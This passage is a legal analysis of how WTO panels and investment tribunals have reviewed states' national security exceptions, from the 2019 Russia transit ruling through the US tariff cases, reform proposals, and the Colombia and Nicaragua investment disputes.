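The panel defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state (7.111). Political and economic disputes between governments are normal and do not qualify unless they raise concerns about defence or about law and order (7.75).

Russia at first said only that the emergency had occurred in 2014 and that Ukraine knew all about it. Ukraine claimed not to know what Russia meant. At the panel's second meeting, Russia asked a question it called hypothetical. Would it be an emergency if there was unrest in a neighbouring country close to the border, the neighbour had lost control of that border, refugees were crossing it, and other countries had imposed sanctions without the UN's authority? When the panel asked how closely this matched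 reality, the Russian representative pointed to a paragraph in a report that Ukraine had submitted to the WTO in 2016. In that paragraph, Ukraine blamed its poor economic results partly on the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in the east.

The panel accepted this as enough to identify the situation (7.119). It relied on the foreign sanctions against Russia and two UN General Assembly resolutions to decide whether the situation was an emergency. The March 2014 resolution concerned Ukraine's territorial integrity. The December 2016 resolution condemned Russia's occupation of Crimea and referred to the Geneva Conventions, which apply in armed conflict. Russia had voted against both resolutions and did not cite them in its defence. Ukraine had submitted them as evidence, but they helped Russia's case.

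The panel found that an emergency had existed since 2014 and that Russia had taken all the measures during it (7.126). It declined to say who was responsible for the emergency because it considered the question irrelevant (7.121).

This part of the ruling is also the best counterargument to the American claim that there are no legal criteria. The panel compared the dates of the measures with the dates of a publicly known conflict, without having to judge what Russia's security required.

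### Stating the interest

The panel considered essential security interests to be those that concern a state's basic functions of protecting its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home (7.130). The specific interests depend on a country's situation and perceptions, so each member generally defines its own (7.131). But a member must do so in good faith and cannot "elevate any concern" to an essential security interest (7.132). It must also state the interest well enough to show that it is real (7.134).

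The further an emergency is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more specific the member must be about its security interests, because they are less obvious (7.135). A government with fighting across its border has less to explain than a government facing only diplomatic tension.

Russia never named the interest it was protecting and mentioned only features of the emergency that affected the security of its border with Ukraine. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the situation was very close to the "hard core" of war (7.136–7.137). A government that invoked, for example, a long quarrel over cyberattacks would presumably have lost with an equally vague statement.

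### The plausibility test

Good faith also applies to the connection between the interest and the measures. The panel required only that the measures be "not implausible as measures protective of these interests" (7.138). They would fail if they were so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that it was implausible that Russia had adopted them to protect itself (7.139).

Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the EU. The panel accepted that they were a direct response to the agreement taking effect, but said this was only part of the explanation (7.141). Ukraine's turn towards the EU, the change of government and the break with Russia were all connected, so a response to the agreement was not unrelated to the emergency (7.142). The 2014 restrictions prevented traders from evading Russia's food ban, which was a response to foreign sanctions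 over the same conflict (7.143). All the measures also restricted traffic from Ukraine while the border between the two countries was insecure (7.144). The panel therefore found them plausible enough as security measures (7.145).

The remaining question was whether the restrictions were necessary, which the panel said was for Russia to determine (7.146). The panel did not consider whether Russia could have protected itself with less harm to trade, although a panel would consider this under GATT's ordinary exceptions for matters such as public health. Russia had met every condition, so it had broken no obligation.

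Russia won with little argument because the panel required little. Public documents established the emergency, and its closeness to war made the security interest obvious. Russia had to show only that the restrictions were not absurd as a form of protection, not that they worked. If the panel had judged necessity itself, as the ICJ did under Nicaragua's treaty, Russia would probably have lost by arguing so little.

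### Trade interests under a new name

The panel's example of bad faith was a member that tries to escape its commitments "simply by re-labelling trade interests" as essential security interests (7.133). Suppose a government wants to protect its furniture makers from a neighbour's cheaper products, so it imposes a tariff on the neighbour's furniture and declares that a strong furniture industry is essential to national security. The two countries are arguing about fishing rights, but nobody expects them to fight. The defence fails immediately, because such a dispute is not an emergency in international relations.

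Now suppose that civil war breaks out in the neighbouring country, close to the border. This is an emergency, so the government may define its security interests. It still cannot rely on the health of its furniture industry, which is the same trade interest it had before the war. It could claim a genuine interest in keeping weapons out, but the tariff lets every lorry through once the duty is paid, so it is not plausible as protection against weapons.

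If the government instead closed the border to lorries carrying furniture, saying that smugglers hid weapons in them, it would probably win. The furniture makers would benefit from the closure, but a panel applying the 2019 test would have no reason to find out whether they had asked for it.

A government that faces no emergency might invoke item (ii) of the list instead. Armies need many ordinary goods, and Voon warns in *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2020) that a broad reading of the item's reference to military supplies could open a major loophole. Russia had not invoked item (ii), so the panel did not have to decide how far it extends.

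### Is the reading of the text sound?

The panel was right that a state cannot judge for itself whether there is an emergency, but its main argument, that the list of circumstances would otherwise be useless, is weaker than it looks. A limit can bind a state even if no tribunal may enforce it, as with the footnote in the Peru agreement. On Russia's reading, an honest government could still use the list to decide when it may invoke the exception.

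The word order is a better argument. "Which it considers" comes directly before "necessary", while "taken in time of war" describes the action itself. A drafter who wanted each state to judge the emergency could easily have said so, and the American delegation had considered such wording in 1947 and rejected it.

The definition of an emergency is more open to criticism. On the day of the ruling, a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), called "heightened tension or crisis" a low standard. It argued that the United States could meet this standard by pointing to any of its current military operations abroad. If so, a large military power is nearly always in an emergency, and the objective trigger does little to restrain it. The United States would still have to connect its measures to that emergency, which the post said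 would be very difficult for its metal tariffs.

Russia was also relying on an emergency that it had done much to create. Under customary law, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, but Article XXI contains no such condition. Reading one into it would have repeated the CMS tribunal's mistake and required three trade arbitrators to rule on who was to blame for the war. The panel's choice not to add the condition was reasonable, but it allows a state to attack its neighbour and then use the fighting to justify restricting the neighbour's trade.

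The panel derived the plausibility test from good faith, since the test does not appear in Article XXI. The test is in some tension with letting Russia judge necessity, because a measure with no connection to a danger cannot be necessary to meet it. The two are consistent if plausibility is evidence of honesty. If no sensible government could believe that a measure protects it, the government making the claim probably does not believe it either.

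### Passenger coaches and customs duties

Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen accept that the panel's legal approach fits the design of Article XXI, but argue that its finding on plausibility was circular and ignored the economics. Their best evidence is the July 2016 ban, which applied to goods that carried a customs duty. Passenger coaches for trains with a top speed between 140 and 250 kilometres an hour carried a duty of 10 per cent, so Russia banned their transit. Faster coaches were duty-free, so they could still cross Russia by way of Belarus, though there is no obvious security reason to treat them differently.

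They conclude that Russia chose the goods to protect tariff revenue, and that there was therefore no plausible link with security. The revenue explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, stopping dutiable goods loses revenue. Their estimate that duties on Ukraine's leading exports to Kazakhstan came to at least $70 million in 2013 applies the standard tariff rates, even though the two countries then had a free trade agreement. Russia may have been more worried about smuggling, since traders gain most by diverting dutiable goods to the Russian market. But that is also an economic reason, so their main point still holds.

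Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen also argue that a government worried about security would have banned all Ukrainian goods, or chosen which ones to ban by how dangerous they were. The first half of this argument is unconvincing, because a partial restriction may simply be a milder one, and a test that favoured total embargoes would do more damage to trade.

Much depends on whether weakening an opponent's economy counts as protecting one's own security. If it does, customs duties were a convenient way to choose which goods to restrict, because most of Ukraine's leading exports to the two countries carried them. The embargo on Argentina during the Falklands war also relied on economic pressure, since nobody thought Argentine imports were dangerous in themselves. If economic pressure does not count, the ban on slower coaches looks indefensible. Russia never said which kind of protection it had in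 mind, and the panel did not require it to.

The panel showed that the restrictions arose from the conflict, but not how they protected Russia from it. It could have used its power to request information to ask why customs duty mattered, without deciding for itself whether the restrictions were necessary. The ICJ had questioned Japan's sample sizes in much the same way, though under a clause that gave Japan less discretion. As the panel applied it, the plausibility test will catch little protectionism aimed at an opponent during a real conflict. In peacetime, the main check on protectionism is the requirement that an emergency exist.

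### Who accepted the ruling

Neither side appealed. Ukraine announced on 15 April that it would not, and it welcomed the panel's analysis (Lawson, 2019, *Ukraine Won't Appeal Landmark WTO National Security Ruling*). WTO members adopted the report on 26 April. At that meeting, Ukraine complained that the panel "improperly bore the burden of proof" and made Russia's case for it, but said the findings were more positive than negative for the WTO's dispute system.

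Russia was also pleased, although the panel had rejected its main argument, that no one could review its security measures. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *WTO confirms decision of arbitrators on transit dispute between Ukraine and Russia* (2019), Russia's economy minister, Maxim Oreshkin, called the decision precise and welcomed it in the context of the country's dispute with the United States over the metal tariffs. In that dispute, Russia hoped to benefit from a review of American security measures.

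The United States called the ruling "seriously flawed" and "unpersuasive" (Bloomberg Law, *U.S. Calls WTO National Security Ruling 'Seriously Flawed'*, 2019). Voon records two of its complaints. First, the United States objected that the panel had made Russia's case on item (iii), where Russia had offered no arguments of its own. This is a fair criticism, and Ukraine shared it, but it fits badly with the American view that Russia did not need to argue anything. Second, the United States objected that the panel had written twenty pages of advisory opinions on most of Ukraine's claims. There the panel found that in normal times Ukraine would have had a good initial case that the restrictions broke the rule on freedom of transit. The panel had explained that the Appellate Body might need this analysis if it reversed the ruling on security (7.154).

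The review left Russia's restrictions on transit to Kazakhstan in place, as a ruling that the dispute was non-justiciable would have. But governments with weaker excuses could no longer count on winning just by invoking Article XXI. Although a WTO report binds only the parties to the dispute, later panels are expected to take adopted reports into account. Voon thinks the panel closed a major loophole while still deferring considerably to Russia, and did the best it could in an almost impossible situation. That seems right, even if the panel could have asked Russia more questions.

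The ruling's value therefore depended on whether a government that lost would comply. According to the blog post, the United States probably would not comply if a panel ruled against its metal tariffs.

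## WTO rulings after 2019 and the United States' rejection of review

WTO panels reviewed security claims in six more reports between 2020 and 2022. The government invoking security lost on at least one point in each, and none of the reports became binding.

### Saudi Arabia and the pirate broadcaster

Saudi Arabia broke off relations with Qatar in June 2017 and then blocked the Qatari broadcaster beIN, which held the rights to show the English Premier League and other major competitions. In August a service called beoutQ began transmitting pirated copies of beIN's broadcasts and selling subscriptions to Saudi viewers. Saudi law firms would not act for beIN because of official measures against showing sympathy for Qatar, and the Saudi authorities did not prosecute beoutQ. Qatar complained under TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, which has a security exception worded like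 GATT's.

The panel in *Saudi Arabia – Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) applied the 2019 test almost unchanged. The blog post *Saudi Arabia-IP Rights and the security exception* (2020) pointed out that the panel offered little justification beyond the agreement of both governments and most third parties. Saudi Arabia said it had "no problem with the good faith test". Russia, a third party that had recently claimed to be the sole judge of its own measures, now accepted the plausibility test. The panel recorded two of the thirteen third parties, Bahrain and the United States, as arguing that each member judges the whole clause for itself.

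The panel found an emergency mainly because Saudi Arabia had cut all diplomatic, consular and economic ties with Qatar, which governments rarely do. It also relied on Saudi accusations that Qatar supported terrorism, without deciding whether they were true. Qatar and Japan objected that this might be circular, since Saudi Arabia's own reaction would prove the emergency that excused it. The panel replied that Qatar was challenging other measures, not the break in relations. This reply was enough to decide the case, but it lets a government strengthen its evidence of an emergency by reacting harshly.

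Saudi Arabia said it was protecting itself "from the dangers of terrorism and extremism", and the panel asked for nothing more precise. It then considered the two measures separately. Saudi Arabia had expelled Qataris and banned them from entering, so keeping them away from Saudi lawyers and courts was plausibly part of a policy of ending all contact. But prosecuting beoutQ required no contact with any Qatari. The piracy also harmed other rights holders, including UEFA and BBC Studios, which had sent the Saudi authorities evidence of it. The panel found the failure to prosecute so remote from the emergency that it could not plausibly be a security measure.

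A measure can therefore fail the plausibility test, though Saudi Arabia made this easy by offering no explanation, even after the European Union said it would welcome one. Saudi Arabia might have argued that ruining beIN protected its security by putting economic pressure on Qatar, since the 2019 panel had not ruled out that kind of protection. The harm to European and Brazilian rights holders would have weakened that argument, but the panel never had to consider it.

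### How grave must an emergency be?

The American metal tariffs failed at an earlier stage. Alexander's *The 2022 U.S. Steel/Aluminum Tariff Ruling* reports that on 9 December 2022 panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, with the same holding on Article XXI in each report. The United States maintained throughout that the clause was self-judging, but *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) describes how it also argued in its closing statements that it had acted during an emergency. The complainants objected to how and when it raised this defence.

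The United States argued that the world's excess capacity to produce steel and aluminium was an emergency in international relations. The panels held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in its gravity and effect on international relations. The evidence included a 2018 communiqué in which the G7 leaders urged governments to deal with excess steel capacity. The WTO (2022) report on China's complaint noted that the communiqué covered many economic topics, and that a similar statement from an OECD meeting proposed more cooperation. These documents showed a serious economic problem that governments were discussing in the usual forums. The panel in that case was not persuaded that the problem amounted to an emergency in international relations.

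The other American case concerned labels on goods from Hong Kong. In June 2020 China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, and arrests of activists and politicians followed. President Trump declared that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough to deserve separate treatment, and in August US customs required goods made there to carry the label "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained. Its commerce secretary said the affected exports were only 0.1 per cent of its total, and that the real aim of the complaint was to defend Hong Kong's status as a separate customs territory.

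In its report of 21 December 2022, the panel required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. *United States—Origin Marking Requirement* (Chaisse and Olaoye, 2023) lists the reasons the panel found none. The United States had restricted its dealings with Hong Kong only in certain areas and had left its tariff treatment largely unchanged. No member, including the United States, had cut diplomatic or economic ties with Hong Kong or China. The panel compared this with the armed conflict in Ukraine and the complete break between Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

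The panels in both American cases departed from the 2019 reasoning. The 2019 panel mainly expected a government to explain more the further its situation was from war. The 2022 panels decided that a situation too far from war was not an emergency, so they never considered whether the United States was being honest. The 2019 panel had also pieced together Russia's emergency from hints and UN resolutions, whereas the United States lost because it had not proved its own.

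The panels also disagreed about the grammar. The metals panels, like the 2019 panel, doubted that grammar alone could settle which parts of the clause "which it considers" applies to. The Hong Kong panel analyzed the grammar at length and found "no basis in the text" for the American view that these words also cover the emergency. A losing government can more easily dismiss all the rulings when the panels reach the same result through different reasoning.

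The stricter trigger addresses the concern that a large military power could nearly always point to some tension abroad. Its main weakness is that it gives governments an incentive to respond more aggressively. In *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*, Maruyama and Wolff (2023) call it bizarre that the United States might have won if it had responded more aggressively to events in Hong Kong. Both are former general counsels of the US Trade Representative, and Wolff was also a deputy director-general of the WTO. Their objection is strong against the Hong Kong report, in which the panel treated a mild response as evidence of a mild problem. It does little to justify the metal tariffs, since harsher tariffs would not have turned a glut of steel into something like a war.

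### Appeals that nobody can hear

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal, and the United States has blocked all new appointments for years. The body has been unable to take new cases since December 2019 and now has no members. According to a notice on antidumping.vn, *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020), WTO members cannot adopt a panel report until the appeal is over. An unadopted report binds nobody, so a losing government can avoid being bound by appealing. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

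| Case | Ruling on the security defence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia | Denying beIN lawyers excused; failing to prosecute beoutQ not excused | Saudi Arabia appealed on 28 July 2020; the two governments later withdrew the dispute |
| China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye against the United States (metal tariffs) | No emergency | United States appealed in January 2023; no judges to hear the appeals; reports not adopted |
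| Hong Kong against the United States (origin labels) | No emergency | United States appealed on 26 January 2023; no judges to hear the appeal; report not adopted |

*Ad Hoc Appeal Arbitration under DSU Article 25* (2020) reports that Qatar tried to avoid this outcome by proposing that arbitrators hear the Saudi appeal. The dispute ended instead when the two countries repaired their relations, according to Voice of the Cape's *Qatar, Saudi Arabia withdraw WTO legal disputes amid regional reconciliation*. By March 2026, 61 WTO members had joined a standing arrangement to use arbitrators for appeals, but the United States is not among them.

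Appeals into the void have spread well beyond security cases and the United States. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, counts more than thirty, over half of them by developing countries. By late September 2026, the United States had blocked the selection of new appeal judges for the hundredth time, as Law360 reported in *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

### Is litigation futile?

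The US Trade Representative's office rejected the metals rulings as "flawed" and said that the United States would not remove the duties because of them, according to FX Empire's *WTO finds U.S. metals import tariffs imposed by Trump were not justified*. In March 2026 the United States made a more general case in a paper, *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*. *Further Perspectives* argues that litigation over security measures is "futile" because a ruling will not change a government's mind about what its security requires, and no government would or should withdraw a measure that it considers essential. It adds that such litigation draws the WTO into political quarrels and makes it less useful as a place to negotiate.

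Maruyama and Wolff make the same argument without assuming that governments are honest. They say that even a government with a dubious case tends to hold its position because it has publicly called the measure a matter of national security, and that a panel of former diplomats and academics is unlikely to change its mind. They conclude that security claims are non-justiciable in practice, whatever Article XXI means.

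This is the best argument against review, and the record since 2019 partly supports it, as no government has withdrawn a security measure because it lost at the WTO. But no losing government has faced a binding ruling, mainly because of the United States, so the United States can hardly cite the failure of these rulings as independent evidence that review cannot work.

The argument also leaves out the consequences of ignoring a binding ruling. If the losing government keeps its measure, WTO members can authorize the winner to withdraw trade benefits of equal value. A government that expects to lose may therefore not invoke security at all. Nobody can count the claims that review deters, and the few cases that reach a panel are probably the ones in which governments are most determined.

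The claim that review harms the WTO is more plausible, because the United States is powerful enough to make it true. Maruyama and Wolff think the United States will not accept binding rulings again unless security is exempt. But by their own account, the United States blocked the Appellate Body over other complaints, about anti-dumping duties and subsidies to Chinese state companies. Exempting security might therefore not restore the Appellate Body.

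The United States has not invoked security to defend every measure. In January 2026 a panel ruled against its tax credits for clean-energy projects built with American materials, which it had defended under the exception for public morals. It had invoked security only for a related rule on electric cars, which China stopped challenging after Congress ended that credit. On the United States' own reading of Article XXI, invoking security for the other credits would have ended the review immediately. This is modest evidence that a state can hold itself back even when it claims to be the only judge. But the United States risked little by doing so, because it could still block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

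### The proposals of 2024 and 2026

In December 2024, the Biden administration proposed that WTO members adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions. Under this interpretation, a panel would only note a government's invocation in its report, without reviewing it. Affected countries could instead bring a non-violation claim, a complaint that a measure, even if lawful, has taken away benefits they expected from the agreement. The United States wrote that "rebalancing can take place" this way without interfering in a government's security decisions.

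The March 2026 proposal would likewise limit panels to noting that a member has invoked the exception. It states explicitly that each member decides both whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances, such as an emergency, exists. This addition changes little in practice, since panels would review nothing under either proposal. The removal of non-violation claims from the section on security is a bigger change. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, a blog post published just after the proposal, raised the question of whether the United States still regards such claims as the proper remedy.

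The omission matters because the 1947 negotiators accepted the clause partly on the assurance that countries losing trade could seek redress. In January 1948 a working party repeated that a security measure could be "entirely consistent with the Charter" and still give other members a right to complain about lost benefits. This history supports the 2024 proposal, at least on the remedy, but the 2026 paper does not mention it.

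Naidu warns that the proposal would create a "zone of immunity" for industrial policy, because a government could put any subsidy or tariff beyond review by describing it in terms of security. Naidu was writing for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, but not stating its official position. Naidu argues that only members with enough geopolitical weight could use this immunity. That seems partly right, because a small country that invoked the exception would be much more exposed to retaliation than a powerful one. But nothing in the American text would stop a small country from invoking it, as Ghana did in 1961.

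Other members have mostly discussed the broken appeals system rather than the security clause. In December 2025, Brazil called for a political commitment to stop appealing into the void, and the least developed countries asked for "an impartial and independent adjudication system". In January 2026, the European Union was willing to discuss dispute settlement "when the conditions are right". These members spoke before the March proposal, so they were not responding to it, but their positions run counter to it.

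Trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. They did not agree on an overall declaration or a reform plan, according to *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Junio, 2026). At the end of June, the chair of the WTO's General Council began a new phase of reform talks in Geneva, with dispute settlement on a separate track.

Naidu points out that three-quarters of the WTO's members, or 125 of 166, can adopt an interpretation, so the American proposal does not need unanimity. Naidu considers this a viable route. The procedure does allow it, but adoption looks politically unlikely given how few governments supported the American reading in the Russian and Saudi cases.

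### Paying for the exception instead of defending it

Maruyama and Wolff propose that panels stop reviewing security claims and that, in return, every country that lost trade have an immediate right to retaliate to the same value. Suppose a government's security tariff costs Norway $100 million a year in steel exports. The two governments would have about 60 days to agree on compensation, such as lower tariffs on Norwegian fish. If they failed, Norway could restrict $100 million of imports from that country. A panel could later decide whether $100 million was too much, but not whether the tariff protected security.

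WTO members already use a similar procedure when one of them wants to withdraw an ordinary tariff promise. The proposal would also be quicker than litigation, which takes three to five years while the restriction stays in place. And it would provide a legal basis for retaliating without waiting for permission, which large traders already do. The European Union retaliated against the metal tariffs, arguing that they were really safeguards. The 2022 panels ruled for the complainants but held that the safeguard rules did not apply, because the United States had acted under the security exception. The complainants therefore lost their main legal argument for retaliating without permission.

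A weakness of the plan is that the harm done by retaliation depends on which country retaliates. Norway could hardly hurt the American economy by restricting $100 million of imports, and might hurt its own consumers more. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022), a blog post written soon after the rulings, doubted that Norway, Switzerland or Türkiye would start rebalancing even after a favourable report. Retaliation after a normal WTO ruling has the same weakness, but a small country at least gets a finding that it was in the right.

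Under the plan, a government also faces retaliation whether or not its security claim is honest. If an invaded country bans the invader's goods, the invader gains a right to retaliate for its lost exports, which it would not have under the 2019 test. Maruyama and Wolff criticize that test for excusing Russia, but their plan would have given Ukraine no remedy beyond whatever retaliation it could afford.

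Lost trade also does not always measure the harm. Hong Kong sued over its status, with very few exports at stake. In the beoutQ case, European football leagues that had no part in the dispute bore some of the losses.

For the United States, the European Union or China, a right to retaliate quickly and predictably might discourage weak security claims better than rulings that nobody enforces. Smaller countries would do better with a working court, but they do not have one now, and a legal right to retaliate is still worth something to them. On balance, giving up rulings in exchange for this right would improve on the present deadlock, provided governments kept an exemption for countries responding to an armed attack. Applying that exemption would require someone to decide who had attacked whom, which is the kind of question the United States wants to keep away from panels.

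## Colombia and Nicaragua before investment tribunals

The United States can keep WTO rulings on its security measures from binding it by appealing them to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal. Investment awards bind a government without any appeal, so a state that wants to avoid review by investment tribunals has to provide for this in the treaty. Some states have done so by adding text addressed to the arbitrators to their self-judging clauses. In 2024, an investment tribunal applied such a clause in a case about a building site near Medellín, Colombia, the first publicly known case of its kind. The tribunal decided that it could still review whether Colombia had used the clause in good faith.

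### Two ways to keep arbitrators out

The American method is a footnote that the United States included in its 2006 agreement with Peru and repeated that November in a trade agreement with Colombia. The Colombian agreement exempts measures that a party "considers necessary" to protect "its own essential security interests". Unlike GATT's exception, this one lists no circumstances such as war, so a government does not have to show that there was an emergency. The footnote adds, "for greater certainty", that if a party invokes the exception in arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies".

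India's method is to declare that arbitrators may not review security decisions. In letters attached to their 2005 agreement, India and Singapore called these decisions "non-justiciable" and added that "it shall not be open to any arbitral tribunal to review the merits" of them, even when assessing compensation. India and Colombia signed an almost identical note in 2009.

The Indian text is more explicit that a tribunal may not review the decision, while the American text is more explicit about the result the tribunal must reach. Even the Indian text may leave a little room for a good-faith check, because it forbids review of the merits, and a tribunal that checks only for good faith does not ask whether the decision was right. But an arbitrator would have to be bold to rely on that reading when the text uses the word "non-justiciable".

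### A hotel site with a criminal past

*Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia* (2024) is an award from the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration centre. Angel Seda, an American who had already opened a hotel in Medellín, and other investors were developing Meritage, a luxury hotel and apartment complex. According to *Colombia successfully invokes essential security interest exception*, a summary by the think tank IISD, the Attorney General's Office had confirmed that the site was unencumbered.

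Iván López Vanegas, a convicted drug trafficker, had owned the site through a company until 2004. In 2014 he complained to prosecutors that local cartels had forced him to give it up. The Attorney General's Office seized the site in July 2016 under a law on the proceeds of crime. The investors challenged the seizure in the Colombian courts. In January 2019, while those cases were still pending, they also began arbitration, claiming more than $255 million.

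Colombia at first defended the seizure as serving a legitimate public welfare objective. It did not invoke the security exception until February 2022, in its last written submission before the first hearing. The investors replied that a state cannot consider a measure necessary to protect a security interest it has not yet identified.

The tribunal found that the defence was not too late. The treaty sets no deadline, and the footnote refers to a party that "invokes" the exception "in an arbitral proceeding". The tribunal had also held a separate hearing in April 2023, so the investors had a chance to respond.

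This is a better answer to the complaint about procedure than to the investors' main point. The clause protects measures that a state "considers" necessary. If a government seizes land for other reasons and thinks of security almost six years later, it did not consider the seizure necessary for security when it acted. Colombia's stronger argument was that the forfeiture case was still running, and that criminal investigators had since connected the site's history to the Oficina de Envigado, a major criminal organization. The arbitrators accepted this, noting that the forfeiture law already targeted the proceeds of drug trafficking, so the interest itself was not new.

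The investors called the late defence a pretext, but the tribunal said it could not speak to Colombia's "tactical considerations". That is an odd gap in a review of good faith, because whether a government raised a defence honestly depends partly on why it raised it.

### The American submission

The United States took part as the other party to the treaty and argued that the words "it considers" and the footnote together prevented even good-faith review. It expected its treaty partners to act in good faith, but said that this did not authorize a tribunal to check whether they had, and that only the two governments could do so.

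The arbitrators asked what an investor could do if a state invoked the exception arbitrarily. The American representative did not "have a specific process or avenue in mind", but suggested that the investor could turn to its own government. For Seda, that would have meant asking for help from the United States, which was supporting Colombia's defence and wanted the exception to remain unreviewable.

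Colombia originally asked the tribunal to check only for good faith. By the 2023 hearing, it mainly relied on the American argument that the issue was non-justiciable. Its first fallback was that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction, and its second was that Colombia had invoked the exception in good faith.

### Why the tribunal still reviewed the decision

The ICSID tribunal had no doubt that the clause was self-judging, but held that states must exclude review explicitly and unambiguously, and that the two states party to the treaty had not. The agreement between India and Singapore does this, as does Colombia's own note with India. The arbitrators also reasoned that if a tribunal has to "find" that the exception applies, the exception does not apply automatically. They feared that an unreviewable exception would undermine legal certainty for investors, whom the treaty is meant to protect but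 who have no part in writing it.

The comparison with India's treaties is only moderately persuasive. The United States signed neither text, and Colombia's note came three years after its agreement with the United States. Völkerrechtsblog's *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2025) objects that clearer wording in another treaty does not cancel the apparent meaning of this one. The argument from "find" is even weaker. The footnote gives the tribunal a task but no choice about the result, and the arbitrators themselves acknowledged that the finding "has a defined outcome".

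A harder problem for the tribunal was that both states now agreed on what their treaty meant, and governments that can amend a treaty together are normally the best authority on it. The tribunal said it had to take such an agreement into account but did not have to follow it. It also doubted that there was an agreement, because Colombia had changed its position during the case and the two positions were still not identical. Finally, it said that letting the governments settle the meaning in the middle of a lawsuit could deprive the investors of a fair hearing. This last reason is the strongest, because one of the two governments was the defendant.

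The records of the negotiations favour Colombia more than the tribunal accepted. An American negotiator said that use of the exception "is not subject to court review". A Colombian negotiator said of GATT's similar clause that "no panel is going to say anything". The tribunal treated these records as conclusive, at best, about one state's intentions. But Colombia signed the treaty after hearing the American explanation, and its own negotiator seems to have understood this kind of clause the same way.

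### What is left of the footnote

Critics can fairly say that the tribunal gave the footnote no effect, because it reviewed Colombia's decision just as it would have under an ordinary self-judging clause. Treaty interpreters usually assume that every provision has some effect. No recognized standard of review is less demanding than good faith, so it is hard to see what the footnote does if it does not remove good-faith review.

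The tribunal used this kind of argument against the investors but did not apply it to its own reading of the footnote. The investors had claimed that the exception only prevented a tribunal from ordering Colombia to return the land, and that Colombia still owed compensation. The tribunal answered that the exception would then have almost no effect, because the tribunal would order compensation in an expropriation case anyway.

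The best reply is that drafters use the phrase "for greater certainty" to spell out what they think a clause already means, so the footnote may be deliberately redundant. Its instruction to the tribunal also applies only when a party "invokes" the exception, and a government that does not really consider a measure necessary is arguably misusing the exception rather than invoking it. On this reading, the tribunal would first check that the invocation was genuine and, if so, would have to accept it without examining necessity. The arbitrators came close to saying this when they wrote that the exception removes measures from the treaty "if invoked properly".

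This reading is coherent but strained. Invoking an exception in arbitration normally just means pleading it. The American drafters probably wanted to make it more certain that nobody could review the decision, since their negotiator had said that nobody could. The critics have the better reading of the text. The tribunal's best ground is its presumption that two states must use unmistakable words to take away an investor's access to impartial review. The United States could fairly easily meet that requirement in its next treaty by copying India's wording.

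### Testing the link to organised crime

The tribunal then asked whether Colombia had honestly identified a security interest, and whether the seizure was plausibly connected to it. Colombia said it was fighting organised crime, drug trafficking and money laundering. The investors agreed that fighting these crimes could be an essential security interest but denied that it had anything to do with Meritage.

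Colombia's forfeiture law protects people who buy property in good faith. On the first step, the claimants argued that Colombia, by its own definition, did not need to take land from honest buyers to protect its security. The tribunal answered that national law does not limit the treaty's exception, and that the Colombian courts were still deciding whether these buyers qualified. It conceded that if their good faith had been undisputed, Colombia might have had to explain why that protection did not matter.

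To decide whether the seizure was connected to the fight against organised crime, the tribunal used the plausibility test from the 2019 WTO ruling on Russia. The seizure only had to be capable, on its face, of serving that fight. It did not have to be the main way of doing so, or the measure with the most obvious connection.

The site's history was enough to meet this test. Nobody disputed that the chain of ownership showed traces of crime. López's company gave up the site in 2004, and by 2007 the site had been through at least ten transactions involving eight owners. In 2014 prosecutors included it in an investigation of properties linked to a member of the Oficina de Envigado. The investors objected that Colombia had accused none of them of a crime and had not pursued the alleged criminals' own proceeds. The arbitrators said it was not their job to tell Colombia how to run criminal investigations.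 They would have doubted the link only if the seizure had been entirely disconnected from the fight against organised crime in place, time and the people involved.

Völkerrechtsblog argues that the tribunal strayed into the merits by examining the chain of ownership. That criticism is unconvincing, because nobody can judge whether a connection is plausible without looking at some facts, and the tribunal relied largely on undisputed ones.

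The arbitrators therefore dismissed the claims without deciding whether the seizure would otherwise have breached the treaty, but left the investors free to seek compensation in the Colombian courts. The clause specified no trigger, which helped Colombia a great deal. Wolters Kluwer's *Angel Samuel Seda and Others v Colombia* observes that earlier tribunals had looked for a sufficiently grave emergency, a military purpose or a threat to the whole nation. In this case, an ordinary law enforcement tool qualified. A government fighting organised crime could use the same defence for many other seizures, and a tribunal applying this test would rarely stop it.

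### The occupied avocado farm

The next tribunal was less generous to the government, although the clause was the same except that it had no footnote. Riverside Coffee, a Kansas company, grew avocados and timber trees on its plantation in northern Nicaragua, Hacienda Santa Fé. In April 2018 a planned change to social security set off protests and violence across the country. In late May President Daniel Ortega ordered the police to stay in their barracks. Armed groups, reportedly including many former contras, invaded the plantation in June and July.

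The government chose to negotiate with the occupiers instead of removing them by force. By the time the last of them left in August 2021, the avocado and forestry business was gone. Riverside first claimed $644 million, then reduced its claim to $241 million, plus $45 million in moral damages. Nicaragua invoked the security exception in the 2004 free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic.

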